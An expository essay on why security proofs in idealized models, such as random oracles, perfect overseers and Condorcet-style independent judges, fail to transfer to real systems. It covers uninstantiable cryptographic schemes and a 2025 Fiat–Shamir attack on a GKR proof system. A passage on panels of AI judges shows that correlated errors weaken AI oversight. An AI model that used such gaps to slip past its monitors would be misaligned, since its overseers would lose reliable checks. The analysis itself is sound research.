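# When safety results proved in idealized models fail to transfer to real systems

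## What it means to prove safety in an idealized model

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system cannot fail in some specified way. Cryptographers write such proofs about encryption and digital signatures, and software engineers write them about operating systems. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, researchers write them about artificial agents and the people who supervise them. Nearly all of these proofs are about an idealized model rather than a physical machine or a living person. An idealized model is a mathematical setting that replaces some part of the system with a perfect version so that theorems can be proved. For example, it may replace a computer program with a perfectly random function, or a human supervisor with a judge who never errs.

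Anyone who wants to use the result has to replace the ideal part of the model with something concrete. This replacement is called an instantiation, and the result transfers if the property proved in the model also holds in the real system. It often does, but failures have occurred in an international encryption standard and in Bluetooth, which ships in billions of new devices each year.

### The argument and its missing premise

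The reasoning from theorem to safe system usually runs like this:

1. In the model, no adversary of a given kind succeeds, except with negligible probability.
2. Engineers build a real system after the model.
3. Therefore no adversary of that kind succeeds against the real system.

An adversary is any person or program that tries to make the system fail. The theorem covers only adversaries with the powers it specifies. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) gives the usual cryptographic version. A definition fixes how much computing the adversary can do, how it can interact with the other parties, and what counts as success. The system is secure if every adversary within those limits has only a negligible chance of success, meaning one that shrinks extremely fast as the secret keys get longer.

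The first two steps support the conclusion only if the real parts match the ideal ones in every respect the proof relied on. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, state that a proof about verified software gives a guarantee about the real world only when the formal model matches the system's actual behavior with respect to the property in question. Further deduction inside the model cannot establish that match, so people have to measure, test and inspect the real system.

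A model need not match the real system completely, and how close the match must be depends on the property being proved. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a proof by Khakpour and colleagues that one program on an ARM processor design cannot leak information to another. The manufacturer's manual leaves some results unspecified, and the model represents all of them by a single fixed unknown value, which almost certainly matches no real chip. Murray and van Oorschot think this is probably harmless for the leakage proof, because the manual separately forbids leaks through such values. But the same model would also let someone "prove" that an instruction returns the same unspecified value every time, which would be worthless as a claim about a real chip.

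On October 5, 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) sees no reason to think that a proof that the warning software was correct would have prevented the false alarm. Such a proof compares a program with a specification, and people write both in terms of the same model. If that model omits the moon, the program can match its specification perfectly and still raise a false alarm.

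The philosopher James Fetzer argued that because a program runs on a physical computer, properties proved of it in the abstract could not be guaranteed for the running program. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that mathematics does bear on the physical world, and gives E=mc² as an example. That seems right, but physicists trust the equation because a century of measurement agrees with it. The missing premise, that the machine matches the model, needs the same kind of support. Fetzer was right that the proof alone guarantees nothing about the machine, but wrong if he meant that the proof is useless to engineers. As Murray and van Oorschot point out, someone assessing the system can set aside whatever the proof covers and concentrate on the proof's assumptions.

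### Oracles, hash functions, provers and overseers

An oracle answers any query in one step, and nobody can inspect its inner workings. A random oracle gives each new query a truly random answer and repeats that answer whenever it receives the same query again.

Random oracles stand in for hash functions. A hash function is a short public program that turns any data into a fixed-length output that looks random. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* compares it to a blender. For the hash functions it approves, the US standards agency NIST asks that it be infeasible to find an input that produces an output chosen in advance, and infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output.

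Neither requirement makes a hash function into a random oracle. Writing out a random oracle for inputs of just 256 bits would take a table with 2^256 rows, and no shorter description would do. A hash function fits in a file that anyone can download. An attacker can therefore read its code, look for structure in it, and run it inside another program, while a random oracle only allows queries. Cryptographers have nonetheless long proved schemes secure with a random oracle and then replaced the oracle with a hash function. Canetti and colleagues showed that some schemes proved secure this way become insecure whichever hash function replaces the oracle.

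Many proofs in cryptography, and some in alignment, involve a prover and a verifier. The prover argues for a claim, and the verifier, who has less computing power or less knowledge, checks it. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a professor who sets 100 homework problems and grades ten of them at random. Suppose the student claims that more than half of the answers are right. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, so a student with a perfect paper always passes. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim only with very small probability. If 50 of the answers are wrong, the chance that all ten graded answers are right is about one in 1,700.

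Soundness is always defined for a particular claim. If the student had claimed that every answer was right, a paper with a single mistake would pass this check 90% of the time. The small probability also depends on the professor drawing the problems at random and only after the student has handed in the work. A student who could predict the draw would need to solve only ten problems. Practical proof systems often use a hash function to make the draw, so their soundness can depend on how closely that function resembles a random oracle.

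Alignment research also uses idealized components. An idealized agent is a decision-maker that holds consistent probabilities about everything relevant and always takes the action with the highest expected value given its goals, sometimes with unlimited computing power. A perfect overseer is a human or AI model that judges another AI's outputs correctly every time. Proofs about debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, model human judgment as an oracle.

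A toy environment is a small artificial setting for studying one behavior in isolation, such as a grid of squares with a simulated robot and an off switch. Results from toy environments often come from experiments rather than theorems, but they can fail to transfer to a real system for the same reason proofs can. Smith's remark about military simulations applies here too. Running a program in a simulation tests it against the designers' model of the world, but doesn't show whether that model resembles the world.

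### How the conclusion fails

The most basic problem is an error in the proof, in which case there was never a result to transfer. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, collect dozens of examples from cryptography. The proof for OAEP, a widely adopted way of preparing messages for encryption, had a gap that went unnoticed for seven years. OCB2, a scheme for encrypting and authenticating data together, was published with a proof in 2004 and became an international standard in 2009, but researchers found practical attacks in 2018. Computer-checked proofs have made such errors much less of a worry. According to *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an article in the newsletter Computer Things, it is far rarer for a proof checker to accept a bad proof than for verified code to go wrong in any other way. However, checking a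 proof doesn't show that the model fits the real system.

A correct proof can also rest on a stated assumption that is false for the real system. Cryptographic proofs typically assume that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. Koblitz and Menezes describe an encryption scheme whose designers assumed this about solving a certain family of quadratic equations. The designers claimed 80 bits of security, meaning that an attacker would need roughly 2^80 steps to break the scheme. Albrecht and colleagues recovered the private keys in 5 minutes for one recommended setting and 30 minutes for another. A proof may also depend on an assumption about the equipment. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, provably secure schemes become insecure when the random numbers a device generates are not random enough. Failures like these can be serious, but a reviewer can at least check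 the assumptions because they are stated.

A property that the concrete part has and the ideal part lacks is harder to anticipate, because the model may have no way to express it. Bluetooth pairing is an example. Two devices exchange points on an elliptic curve, each with an x- and a y-coordinate, and derive a secret key from them. Both devices then display a six-digit number computed partly from the exchanged points, and the owner confirms that the numbers agree, which is meant to expose anyone tampering with the messages. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof of security. He treated the points as elements of an abstract group, which have no coordinates, so in his version the whole element went into the six-digit number, whereas in the real protocol only the x-coordinate did. Nine years later Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker could alter the y-coordinates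 in transit without changing the displayed numbers, and would learn the key in about a quarter of attempts. Koblitz and Menezes report that the attack worked against all Bluetooth implementations.

A hash function differs from a random oracle in the same way, since it is a program that others can read and run. Computer memory also differs from its idealized model in this way. Proofs about software commonly assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but row-hammer attacks, which Murray and van Oorschot cite, violate this assumption on real chips. Such an attack does not refute the proof, since the theorem is still true of the model.

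Some cases arguably fit more than one category. The row-hammer case becomes a false assumption once someone writes the assumption down. Computer Things gives another example, in which informal proofs that a standard search method was correct used whole numbers of any size, although numbers in many programming languages overflow past a limit. The article classifies this as proving the wrong property but says it is equally a broken assumption. The distinction is still useful because a reader who checks every assumption an author lists can miss the unlisted ones.

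### One hundred and one judges

A 1785 theorem by the French mathematician Condorcet illustrates the gap numerically. A group of judges votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every judge has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that their errors are independent, so learning that one judge is wrong doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. Under these assumptions, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be right (counting only odd numbers of judges, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

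Take 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time. On average 60.6 of them will be right on a given question, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so a wrong majority needs a shortfall of about two standard deviations. The exact calculation adds up the chances of 51, 52 and so on up to 101 correct votes:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k), for k from 51 to 101, which is about 0.98.

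If all 101 judges instead make the same errors, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook, the majority is right 60% of the time, no more often than a single judge. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to these judges because it assumes that their errors are independent.

Intermediate cases are also possible. Suppose the judges all copy the textbook on one question in five and err independently on the rest, with 60% accuracy in both cases. The majority is then right about 90% of the time (0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.98), and adding more judges cannot raise this above 92%. Each judge is still right 60% of the time, so testing the judges one at a time would reveal no difference.

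Judges who never influence one another may still not be independent in the required sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that they may share evidence, concepts and methods, and when those mislead one judge, they tend to mislead the rest.

AI models that judge other AI models' work can make errors that are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, barely better than its best single member at 71.8%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 questions, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.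 The human annotators also disagreed on some of these questions, so the models' answers to those may not be clearly wrong, but Kohli found much the same dependence in a separate task, choosing the better of two responses.

Statisticians summarize such dependence with an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured ρ at 0.39, so nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, 101 judges would be equivalent to about 2.5, and adding more could never raise the figure above 2.6.

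More capable judges do not obviously help. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three frontier models from different companies, each 91–93% accurate. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, and their error correlation of 0.56 was well above that of weaker open models. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number measures lost information and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. In their data, adding weaker models to the three frontier models roughly doubled the effective number but lowered the panel's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on a test of legal knowledge, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the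 time.

If Condorcet's theorem is restated with the shared evidence held fixed, the judges' remaining errors may well be independent. But the competence assumption must then hold for each body of evidence separately, including the misleading ones. Given misleading evidence, most judges are more often wrong than right, so adding judges makes a wrong verdict more certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between the two premises, because holding more shared causes fixed makes independence more believable but competence less so.

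## Cryptographic schemes secure with an ideal hash function and insecure with every real one

Cryptographers who model a hash function as a random oracle assume that it resembles the oracle in whatever way the proof needs. Condorcet stated the premise that fails in his case, but in the 1990s nobody could say in general what resemblance these proofs needed.

### Why cryptographers adopted random oracles

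In the early 1990s, encryption schemes with security proofs tended to be too slow for practical use. *Random Oracles are Practical* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1993) describes one that encrypts each bit of a message with a separate application of a trapdoor permutation f. Anyone can compute f, but only the holder of a secret key can reverse it. If f works on 2,048-bit blocks, a 1,000-bit message becomes a ciphertext of about two million bits.

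With a random oracle, a single application of f is enough. The sender picks a random r and sends f(r), followed by the message combined bit by bit with G(r), the oracle's answer to the query r. The ciphertext is now 3,048 bits long. The receiver recovers r with the secret key, asks the oracle for G(r) and uses it to unmask the message. The security proof is short:

1. An attacker who never asks the oracle about r knows nothing about G(r), so the mask hides the message completely. Asked which of two messages the sender encrypted, this attacker can only guess.
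2. An attacker who does better than guessing must therefore sometimes ask about r.
3. Anyone who runs that attacker and watches its queries will see r, and so will have reversed f without the secret key.
4. By assumption nobody can do this efficiently, so no efficient attacker does noticeably better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the oracle's answers are truly random and that the attacker can get them only through visible queries. A real hash function meets neither condition because its code is public.

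Bellare and Rogaway turned this into a general recipe: define the security goal in a model where everyone shares a random oracle (the random oracle model), design a scheme, prove it secure in that model, and then replace the oracle with a hash function. They called the last step a heuristic and trusted it based on experience. They also warned that the hash functions of the day had too much structure to use unmodified. For example, someone who knew only a text's length and MD5 hash could compute the hashes of certain longer texts that began with that text. Bellare and Rogaway suggested remedies such as discarding part of the output.

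They added a condition, that the scheme must be "independent" of the hash function, but said they would not formalize it. Without this condition, it is easy to construct schemes for which the recipe fails. For any hash function h with 256-bit outputs, one can write a program that holds a secret, queries the oracle on each message it receives, and reveals the secret if the output equals h(message). With a random oracle, the probability of this is 2^-256 per message, but when h replaces the oracle, every message reveals the secret.

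Despite these warnings, many cryptographers believed, according to Canetti and colleagues, that a proof in the random oracle model ruled out "structural flaws", so any attack on the real scheme would have to exploit a weakness of the particular hash function. If so, a better hash function would always fix the problem. But nobody had a general method for transferring security from the model to real systems, and in 1997 Canetti wrote in *Towards Realizing Random Oracles* that cryptographers did not even know how to specify the properties such a method should have.

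### One scheme that fails with every hash function

The program with the secret shows that for every hash function, some scheme fails with it. A designer can avoid this failure by choosing the hash function after seeing the scheme. In 1998, Canetti and colleagues proved the stronger result that a single scheme can be secure with a random oracle and insecure with every hash function, so changing the hash function cannot repair it. Cryptographers call such a scheme uninstantiable.

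The theorem also covers replacing the oracle with a function chosen at random from a large family, instead of one fixed function. Each function in the family has its own seed (a string of bits). Engineers draw a seed at random after the scheme has been designed, then publish it because everyone needs it to compute the function. The scheme's designer cannot predict the seed, so designing the scheme to fail with one known function no longer works.

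### Correlation intractability

Canetti and colleagues first asked what properties a good replacement for a random oracle would need. Its outputs cannot look random to someone who has the code, because that person can compute them all. A weaker requirement is that nobody can find an input that has some rare relationship to its output.

A relation between inputs and outputs is evasive if no efficient program that queries a random oracle can find an input that, together with the oracle's answer, satisfies the relation, except with negligible probability. For example, "the output is all zeros" is evasive, but "the output begins with a zero" is not, because about half of all inputs satisfy it. A family of hash functions is correlation intractable if, for every evasive relation, even someone who knows the seed cannot efficiently find an input that, together with its hash, satisfies the relation.

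No family has this property. The proof uses the relation that x and y satisfy when y = h_x(x), where h_s is the function with seed s, so x serves as both seed and input. Each x has at most one such y, and a random oracle with 256-bit answers returns it with probability at most 2^-256 per query, so the relation is evasive. But someone who knows the seed s can choose s as the input, and the pair s and h_s(s) always satisfies the relation.

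This works because a hash function, unlike a random oracle, has a description short enough to serve as one of its own inputs. Allowing only inputs shorter than the seed does not always remove the impossibility. Canetti and colleagues showed that it remains if an input and its output together are sufficiently longer than the seed. If a relation may involve many inputs at once, it remains even when each input is much shorter than the seed. They left open whether a hash family with long seeds could resist every relation that involves a single input.

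They also reported a positive result by Kobbi Nissim, which applies when inputs are short, seeds are long, and a single efficiently checkable evasive relation is fixed in advance. Nissim's seed is a list of random candidate outputs, and his function returns the first candidate that does not satisfy the relation with the given input. Each such relation therefore has a hash family built to resist it, which is a much weaker result than having one family that resists them all.

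### How the uninstantiable scheme works

The construction starts from a secure signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key signs messages and anyone can check the signatures. Canetti and colleagues modify the signer to output the secret key whenever a message and its hash satisfy the evasive relation. With a random oracle, no efficient attacker can find such a message, so the modified scheme is as secure as the original. When a function from the hash family replaces the oracle, an attacker can request a signature on the function's seed, which satisfies the relation, and receive the secret key.

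So far the scheme is insecure with only one family of hash functions. To make it insecure with every family, the signer reads each message as a seed and the number of a program on a list of all efficient programs. The signer then runs that program with that seed on the message and checks whether the output matches the oracle's. Any hash function the engineers choose is on the list, so an attacker can pass the check by submitting a message with its number and seed. With a random oracle, the outputs match with only negligible probability.

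A signer that has to run any program on the list cannot stay within one fixed polynomial time limit, as a practical scheme must. Canetti and colleagues therefore shifted the work to the attacker, who includes in the message a short proof that the check would succeed. They used a proof system designed by Silvio Micali, which lets the signer verify the proof quickly. The soundness of Micali's system was proved only in the random oracle model, but the attack needs only completeness, because the attacker is proving a true statement.

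If a secure encryption scheme exists, a similar change to it produces an uninstantiable one, and the technique applies to practically any cryptographic task. All these schemes are artificial. Canetti and colleagues called them "unnatural" and did not claim that any scheme in the literature had the same defect.

### The 2015 result on widely used transforms

Brzuska, Farshim and Mittelbach (2015), in *Random-Oracle Uninstantiability from Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, brought the problem closer to practice by studying transforms, which use a hash function to strengthen any scheme with a modest level of security. The Fujisaki–Okamoto transform, which dates from the 1990s, protects encryption against attackers who can obtain decryptions of other ciphertexts. Encrypt-with-Hash replaces the random bits used in encryption with a hash of the public key and the message, so the same message always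 gives the same ciphertext under a given key.

Brzuska and colleagues proved, assuming a strong form of program obfuscation exists, that there is a modestly secure encryption scheme that each of these transforms makes insecure, whichever hash function the transform uses. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. The form they assume, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

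For Encrypt-with-Hash, the specially built scheme attaches an obfuscated program to every ciphertext. The program contains the message and the random bits r used to encrypt it. It takes the code of a hash function as input, runs that code on the public key and the message, and outputs the message if the result matches r. Otherwise it outputs 0.

Before the transform, r is truly random, and almost certainly no hash function's code will produce a match. (The actual program stretches both values into longer strings before comparing them, because otherwise some hash function might match r by accident.) The program then prints 0 on every input, so attaching it is harmless, because nobody can distinguish it from an obfuscated program that always prints 0 and contains no message. After the transform, r is the hash of the public key and the message, so an attacker can make the program print the message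 by giving it the code of the hash function in use.

If the obfuscation works only for circuits, which take inputs of a fixed length, the result rules out every hash function up to a size chosen in advance, but a designer could still try a larger one. If it works for Turing machines, which take inputs of any length, the result rules out every hash function.

Nobody has proved unconditionally that such obfuscation exists. The early candidates relied on new assumptions about multilinear maps. Koblitz and Menezes report that four variants of one such assumption were false, which led to attacks on several obfuscation schemes. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction based on better-studied assumptions, which makes it considerably more believable that such obfuscation exists.

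Even if the condition holds, deployed products are not necessarily breakable, because the attack requires an encryption scheme that attaches the malicious program to its own ciphertexts. Brzuska and colleagues say that nobody knows whether Encrypt-with-Hash is uninstantiable when applied to ElGamal, a standard encryption scheme. The condition does rule out a general guarantee that some hash function makes the transform safe for every modestly secure scheme. Proving that guarantee would also prove that the strong form of obfuscation is impossible.

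### Decades of use as evidence

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes are the best-known defenders of random oracles. In *The random oracle model* (2015), they argue that there is no evidence that a scheme whose proof needs a random oracle is weak in practice for that reason. In a later survey, they say that the only known failures are contrived protocols that violate obvious cryptographic principles. A signer with an instruction to output its own secret key fits that description.

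Koblitz and Menezes also describe drawbacks of avoiding random oracles. Gennaro, Halevi and Rabin designed a variant of RSA signatures whose security proof does not use them, but an attacker can easily construct a public key under which someone else's signature passes as the attacker's own. The attacker could then claim another person's signed lottery entry. Ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed exponent do not have this weakness. Among schemes based on pairings, a type of operation on elliptic curves, those built to avoid random oracles are essentially the only ones known to be directly vulnerable to attacks that induce faults in the pairing computation.

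This comparison is the strongest part of their case. A designer who gives up random oracles usually has to adopt some other assumption, often a complicated and little-studied one, and several of those have failed. The record of safe use comes from schemes whose designers were trying to make them secure, so it supports trust in similar schemes by similar designers, though it is unclear what counts as similar. It gives little reassurance about a scheme from someone who might want it to fail, because a reviewer who relied on the proof alone would approve the 1998 signature scheme. The record also weakened in 2025, when cryptographers made a practical proof system accept false statements.

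Daniel Bernstein has suggested a reading of the random oracle model that avoids some of the difficulty. He treats the random oracle as an assumption that the attack will not exploit any features of the hash function, rather than as a description of the hash function itself. The theorem is then correct for a limited class of attacks, but it does not show whether real attackers will stay within that class.

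### Whether any inference remains

The 1998 paper's three authors disagreed about its meaning and published separate conclusions. Ran Canetti called the random oracle model a bad abstraction. Normally, a security proof shows that breaking a scheme would mean solving a famous hard problem. Canetti pointed out that the model also weakens this benefit, since someone who breaks every real version of a scheme proved secure with a random oracle may not have made the hard problem any easier.

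Oded Goldreich went further, writing that security in the model cannot be taken as evidence about real implementations. He accepted the model only as a sanity check that can expose bad designs, and at the time he advised against including such proofs in published work. When Koblitz and Menezes criticized provable security more broadly, Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that their criticism had fundamental philosophical flaws.

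Goldreich is right that security in the model does not imply security outside it. But his claim about evidence seems too strong, and hard to reconcile with his own description of the model as a sanity check. If insecure designs fail a check more often than secure ones, passing it is evidence of security. Suppose half of all proposed schemes are secure, and the check passes every secure scheme and one in five insecure ones. Then a scheme that passes has a five in six chance of being secure. These numbers are invented, and they would not apply to a scheme that someone had designed to pass.

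Shai Halevi took a position between the other two. He preferred standards built on schemes with random oracle proofs to standards without such proofs, because the proofs rule out a broad class of attacks. He dismissed luck as an explanation for the method's apparent success and considered two others. One was that attacks exist but are hard to find, which becomes less likely with each year that passes without an attack. The other was that the schemes in use share some unidentified feature that makes their proofs carry over to real hash functions.

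### What a rule against contrived schemes would need

If Halevi's third explanation is correct, a defender of random oracles should be able to turn the feature into a rule that admits the schemes people use and excludes the contrived ones. Halevi saw that this is difficult because almost any good scheme has an insecure version, made by adding the harmful instruction. In the random oracle model, the two versions behave alike except with negligible probability. A rule based only on how a scheme behaves in the model will therefore accept both or reject both, so the rule has to refer to how the scheme is built.

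Bellare and Rogaway's independence condition was a rule of this kind. They expected a suitable hash function to work for any protocol that did not deliberately anticipate "the exact mechanism" that would replace the oracle. The 1998 scheme anticipates no particular mechanism, because it is insecure with every real hash function. Excluding schemes with a deliberate trap could strengthen the condition, but reviewers would then have to judge the designer's intent from the design alone.

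Limiting message length would block the original construction, which needs messages long enough to contain the description of a hash function. However, Canetti and colleagues later extended their result to signature schemes for short messages. Forbidding schemes that interpret messages as programs would exclude the 1998 scheme but not the 2015 ones. The 2015 encryption scheme never treats its messages as code, and the transform uses the hash function only by querying it.

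Brzuska and colleagues identified a more promising condition, that the original scheme's ciphertexts must look like random strings. Current obfuscated programs have visible structure, so a scheme that attached one to its ciphertexts would not meet this condition. Two of the transforms they attacked originally had this requirement, though the designers of one had not considered it very important. The protection would disappear if someone found an obfuscator whose output looked random for programs that always print 0. Brzuska and colleagues also designed a new transform that withheld from each encryption step the information their attack needed. They then showed that splitting the hidden program into several parts that run on one another could make an attack possible again.

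Besides blocking the known counterexamples, the defender needs a reason to believe that every scheme the rule admits stays secure with some real hash function. Halevi gave a trivial example of a rule that meets this standard, which admits only schemes that never use the oracle. His more useful example admits schemes that need only a specific property of the oracle, such as a strong form of one-wayness, that cryptographers can build into a real function. The proof then no longer needs a random oracle, because it explicitly assumes that the hash function has that property.

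## A proof system in use that could be made to accept false statements

Before 2025, every known scheme that was secure with a random oracle but insecure with every hash function had a part designed to make it fail, as with the signer that reveals its own secret key. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed the same kind of failure in a standard proof system already in commercial use. An attacker who can choose the program the system checks can make it accept a false statement about that program, whichever hash function the system uses. The weak point is the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which replaces a verifier's random questions with the outputs of a hash function.

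### From random questions to hashes

Many proof systems work by spot checks, like a professor who grades ten of a student's 100 homework problems. The prover first commits to its work, so any later change can be detected. The verifier then sends a random challenge that determines what to inspect, and the prover responds.

A live exchange like this convinces only the verifier who took part, because an outsider reading a record of it cannot rule out that the two parties agreed on the challenges beforehand. This is a problem for blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. According to Quanta Magazine, blockchains run so slowly that they hand most computations to outside computers, which may not be trustworthy. Each of those computers has to convince many strangers that its result is correct.

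In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed letting a hash function choose the challenges. In the homework example, it works like this:

1. The student writes out all the answers and publishes a hash of each one. These hashes are the commitment.
2. The student hashes the commitment, and a rule agreed in advance turns the output into the number of the first problem to grade.
3. The student reveals that answer, then hashes it together with the commitment to get the number of the next problem, and continues until there are ten.
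4. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and grade the ten answers.

In the lecture slides *Fiat-Shamir*, Rothblum gives the general formula for each challenge. If x is the claim and a₁, a₂ and so on are the prover's messages, the i-th challenge is H(x, a₁, …, aᵢ), a hash of the claim and everything the prover has sent so far. The prover can compute all the challenges alone and publish one finished proof.

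Changing any answer changes the commitment and therefore the draw. This prevents a student who dislikes the draw from correcting only the chosen answers, but it also lets the student get a new draw by rewording a wrong answer. With half of the answers wrong, each draw has a one in 1,700 chance of passing, so after 5,000 rewordings there is about a 95% chance that at least one has passed. Practical systems therefore need a far smaller chance of error per attempt. In an example from the blog post *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, a cheater has a 2^-256 chance per attempt and can make 2^50 attempts, for a total chance of success of only 2^-206.

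### The proof with a random oracle

Fiat and Shamir applied their idea to digital signatures. The signer has a secret key s and publishes a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and v = s² mod N, the remainder when s² is divided by N. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random r, computes x = r² mod N, and hashes m and x to get a challenge bit e. The response y is r if e is 0, and r × s mod N if e is 1. Anyone can check that y² mod N equals x if e is 0, or x × v mod N if e is 1. The full scheme does this for many values of r at once, so that a forger cannot just guess the challenge bits.

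Pointcheval and Stern (1996), in *Security Proofs for Signature Schemes*, proved that with a random oracle, forging these signatures is as hard as factoring N:

1. Suppose a forger often succeeds. The forger must have asked the oracle about m and x, since otherwise the challenge bits would be unknown.
2. Run the forger again with the same random choices, but from that query onward give new random answers.
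3. With non-negligible probability, both runs produce a signature on m with the same x values and different challenges. In some position the challenge bit is 0 in one run and 1 in the other.
4. Dividing the two responses in that position gives a square root of v, because (x × v) / x = v.
5. Whoever runs this experiment chose s, but the forger cannot tell which square root of v that was. Half the time, the new root differs from both s and −s, and comparing it with s then reveals a prime factor of N.

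The second step needs an oracle because the person running the experiment supplies the oracle's answers and can change them partway through. A forger who has the code of a hash function computes the answers directly, so nobody can change them. Pointcheval and Stern wrote that such proofs ensure the security of a scheme's overall design "provided the hash function has no weakness".

Cryptographers later used similar arguments for proof systems in general. But in 2001 Boaz Barak published a protocol that is secure when a live verifier draws the challenges but insecure after the Fiat–Shamir transformation, no matter which hash function is used. In 2003 Goldwasser and Kalai proved the same for some three-message identification schemes, the kind of protocol that Fiat and Shamir wanted to turn into signatures, in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm*. These protocols were as contrived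 as the 1998 signature scheme. "Nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way," Canetti told Quanta Magazine, and programmers kept using the transformation.

### A program that computes its own challenge

Arnon and Yogev's *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (2025) describes a toy protocol that essentially captures all the known attacks. In this protocol, a prover claims to know a secret input w such that running a program C on w and a public input x outputs y. Suppose the output is 257 bits long and challenges are 256 bits long.

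1. The verifier receives a digest of C, which is a short string computed from the program, much like a hash.
2. The prover sends a commitment to w.
3. The verifier replies with a random challenge ρ.
4. The prover sends C and w.
5. The verifier accepts if C matches the digest, w matches the commitment, and C's output is either y or a 0 followed by ρ.

The last option is a deliberate loophole, but it is harmless when a live verifier draws ρ at random. The prover fixes the program and its inputs before ρ is drawn, so the output is a 0 followed by ρ with probability at most 2^-256.

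After the Fiat–Shamir transformation, ρ is a hash of the program's digest, x, y and the commitment. The program can compute ρ while it runs. Writing a precomputed ρ into the program would not help the prover, because changing the program changes its digest and therefore ρ. Arnon and Yogev describe a prover who chooses a program that hashes the same data as the verifier and outputs a 0 followed by the hash. The prover claims that this program outputs 257 ones. The verifier always accepts this claim, although it is false for every secret input because the output always begins with 0.

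None of this contradicts the proof with a random oracle. In that proof, cryptographers fix the interactive protocol first and introduce the oracle afterwards, so the program C in the claim being checked has no access to the oracle and cannot compute the challenge ρ. The proof depends on this limit, which always holds in the model. It fails once a short public program replaces the oracle, because C can contain a copy of that program.

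The attack only needs to evaluate the hash function and doesn't exploit any flaw in it. Arnon and Yogev point out that the attack would work just as well with a truly random oracle if C were allowed to query that oracle. Using a stronger hash function therefore wouldn't prevent the attack.

Legitimate programs sometimes contain the hash function too. In a recursive proof, the prover shows that a verifier accepted an earlier proof, which lets a system compress many proofs into one. The program being checked is then the verifier, which has to compute the Fiat–Shamir hashes. The usual security proof in the random oracle model cannot cover this case, because no program can contain a random oracle.

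### The attack on a GKR-based system

The 2025 work grew out of a prize that the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency ether, planned to offer for attacks on the Fiat–Shamir transformation. Entrants would choose the proof protocol, and the transformation would use Poseidon, a popular hash function. In October 2024 the foundation asked Ron Rothblum to review a draft of the announcement. According to Quanta Magazine, he replied that the wording was too loose, because cryptographers had known for decades about contrived protocols that fail with every hash function. He was startled to learn that the foundation's cryptographers did not know this, and he then began collaborating with two of them, Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov.

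The researchers chose a proof system built on the GKR protocol, named after its designers, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum. Goldwasser and Kalai had also written the 2003 paper on insecure identification schemes. The system lets a prover show that a program, given a secret input, produces a certain output. The prover commits to the secret input but not to the program's intermediate steps, which keeps the prover's work low and is one of the protocol's main attractions.

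Khovratovich and colleagues proved two main theorems about this system:

- For every choice of the Fiat–Shamir hash function, there is an explicit program for which an attacker can produce an accepted proof of a false statement.
- For every program and every output the attacker wants, there is another program that behaves identically on all inputs, and for which the attacker can produce an accepted proof of that output, whether or not it is correct.

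Unlike the toy protocol, GKR has no deliberate loophole, but its spot checks always leave a false claim a tiny chance of passing. A program that can compute the challenge can arrange to pass at the place the verifier inspects.

An attacker using either theorem must know the hash function and commitment scheme, which are public, and must choose both the program and its secret input. The verifier must also be willing to check claims about that program. Khovratovich and colleagues describe versions of the attack in which the program does not depend on the hash function or commitment scheme. These versions either need a program with a very long chain of dependent steps, which makes them less practical, or rely on additional assumptions that the researchers consider reasonable.

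The second theorem has more serious consequences. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a program that grades homework. An attacker could replace it with one that gives every paper the same grade as before, then get the proof system to accept a proof that a set of wrong answers had been graded "correct". Testing the new program on sample papers would not reveal the attack. Any guarantee of security would have to depend on how the program is written, not just on what it computes.

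Polyhedra, a company that offers a version of the proof system, learned of the attack in late January 2025, when the three researchers were preparing to post their paper. It quickly released a patch using a countermeasure they had suggested in the paper.

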